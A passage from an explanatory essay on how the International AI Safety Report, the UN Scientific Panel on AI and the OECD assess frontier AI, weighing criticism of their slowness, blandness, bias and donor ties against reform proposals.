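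American experts also remain involved elsewhere. Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer sit on the UN Panel in a personal capacity. An organiser of international AI safety events told Axios that Americans had attended, though "not necessarily always" from the government.

The lack of an American nominee to the Safety Report could matter more later. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme that gives the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. If American officials learn something alarming that way, they would have no nominee through whom to pass on even a general warning.

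### The case for official consensus

The UN Panel notes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A minister in such a country could read METR's results, but would have trouble judging whether METR was right or whether a rival group had a better method. A report that experts from dozens of countries have checked gives that minister a reasonable place to start. It is also harder for opponents to dismiss as marketing or lobbying.

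Official projects can reach people and information that an independent blogger could not. Company staff reviewed both editions of the Safety Report and could correct mistakes about their own models. The benefit has been fairly modest so far, since the Report relies on published research and company reviewers have little incentive to volunteer bad news. But a company may find it easier to share information with a body its own government supports than with a critic.

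Official reports can also help rivals negotiate. If American and Chinese officials use the same definitions, they can at least be sure they are discussing the same thing. Participants at a Brookings dialogue in July 2026 noted that the Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) now appear in Chinese AI law, and that California's rules on reporting AI incidents draw partly on the report. Adopting a report's categories is a much smaller step than accepting its findings, but few other documents on AI have influenced lawmakers in both China and California.

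Supporters also see official assessments as protection from hype. The OECD complains that AI will either save the world or destroy it, depending on the source, and wants policymakers to be able to check technology leaders' claims for themselves. That aim is worthwhile because AI companies have products to sell and money to raise. But a minister can't use ratings from November 2024 to check a claim about a model released in November 2026. Over those two years, official sources also misled readers more by underestimating AI than by exaggerating it.

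### The charges of slowness, blandness and bias

The OECD's capability ratings can fairly be criticized as slow. That criticism is weaker for the Safety Report and the UN Panel, whose evidence was only a month or two old at publication. The problem with those two is the long wait until the next edition.

The charge of blandness is stronger. The UN Panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the report presents a "smoothed broad consensus". A reader can't tell which findings the members argued about. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so at least one of these critics did not oppose the idea from the start.

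Neutral wording can also obscure who is responsible. The Panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", which leaves out the companies that build and sell them. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the Panel for this but approves of a passage that identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. The passage shows that the Panel can be direct when its members agree.

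Tucker and colleagues also argue that the Panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of its most prominent members. They ask how the Panel chose its priorities, without questioning anyone's integrity. The same question applies to the Safety Report, since Bengio was publicly worried about catastrophic risk before its first edition appeared.

Selection of this kind could lead a report to exaggerate the dangers or give them too much space compared with other problems. There is little evidence of exaggeration. The Safety Report's contributors include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote a book criticising inflated claims about AI, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expects modest gains from it. The Report's statements about hacking and long tasks turned out to be too cautious, whereas critics of alarmism would expect them to be overstated.

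The complaint about space is harder to answer. A chapter on loss of control takes pages and expert time that could have gone to biased lending software. Accurate forecasts about loss of control don't prove that it deserved priority, because that depends on how a government weighs a small chance of disaster against harm that is already happening.

Donor ties and members' employment raise separate doubts about the Panel. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Readers need to know about these ties, even though they may influence the Panel in different directions. An employee might play down a risk that a safety-minded donor would emphasise.

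### Proposals for reform

The UN Panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues want it to publish the amounts, along with a declaration of interests for every member. The European Medicines Agency already publishes such declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues also propose a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for when a member must step aside.

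Two of their proposals concern the Panel's structure. Donors would pay into a common pool, so that nobody could link a government's money to a particular finding. The Panel's scientific work would also be separate from its secretariat, which belongs to a UN office with policy aims of its own. The two are already partly separate, because the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel's members on content and to the United Nations University on administration.

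To avoid blandness, Tucker and colleagues ask the Panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, records of its discussions and the competing views on disputed questions. They also want standard terms for confidence, like those the IPCC uses. These changes would take little work and help readers more than another round of review. But full records could make members more guarded in meetings, so summaries of each dispute might work better than transcripts.

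The Panel could go further and ask each member for a numerical estimate on the main questions, then publish all 40 estimates without names. In the earlier example of six experts, readers would see that four expected month-long software projects by 2031 and one not until 2060. Members would not have to negotiate a range or give up their views to reach agreement. Many of the 40 are not forecasters, so the results would be more useful for showing how much members disagree than for predicting what will happen.

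Other proposals aim to speed up reporting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that working groups produce reports every six months, with extra ones on urgent topics. Each group could release a preliminary draft as soon as its own members approved it, before wider consultation. An advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes, which would let it record an objection without deleting the finding. Footnotes are a better way to give governments a voice than line-by-line approval, as long as they are kept brief.

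Several participants in the Brookings dialogue wanted continuous assessment, because models keep changing after release. They also suggested that AI companies share some information with the public and other information only with trusted institutions and evaluators. That could give official bodies better evidence, but readers would have to trust conclusions they couldn't check.

The OECD also plans to have expert groups study the main AI research programmes and identify which of its capability ratings might soon jump. This could partly make up for slow updates, though a list of expected breakthroughs would need updating too.

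The UN Panel is in the best position to try some of these ideas. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have more influence over the Panel, and richer countries strongly resisted. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the Panel and adopted a vague resolution instead, so its leaders have to write the rules themselves. The Panel can therefore decide how to record dissent without asking the Assembly first. Its next annual report is due before the New York meeting in May 2027.
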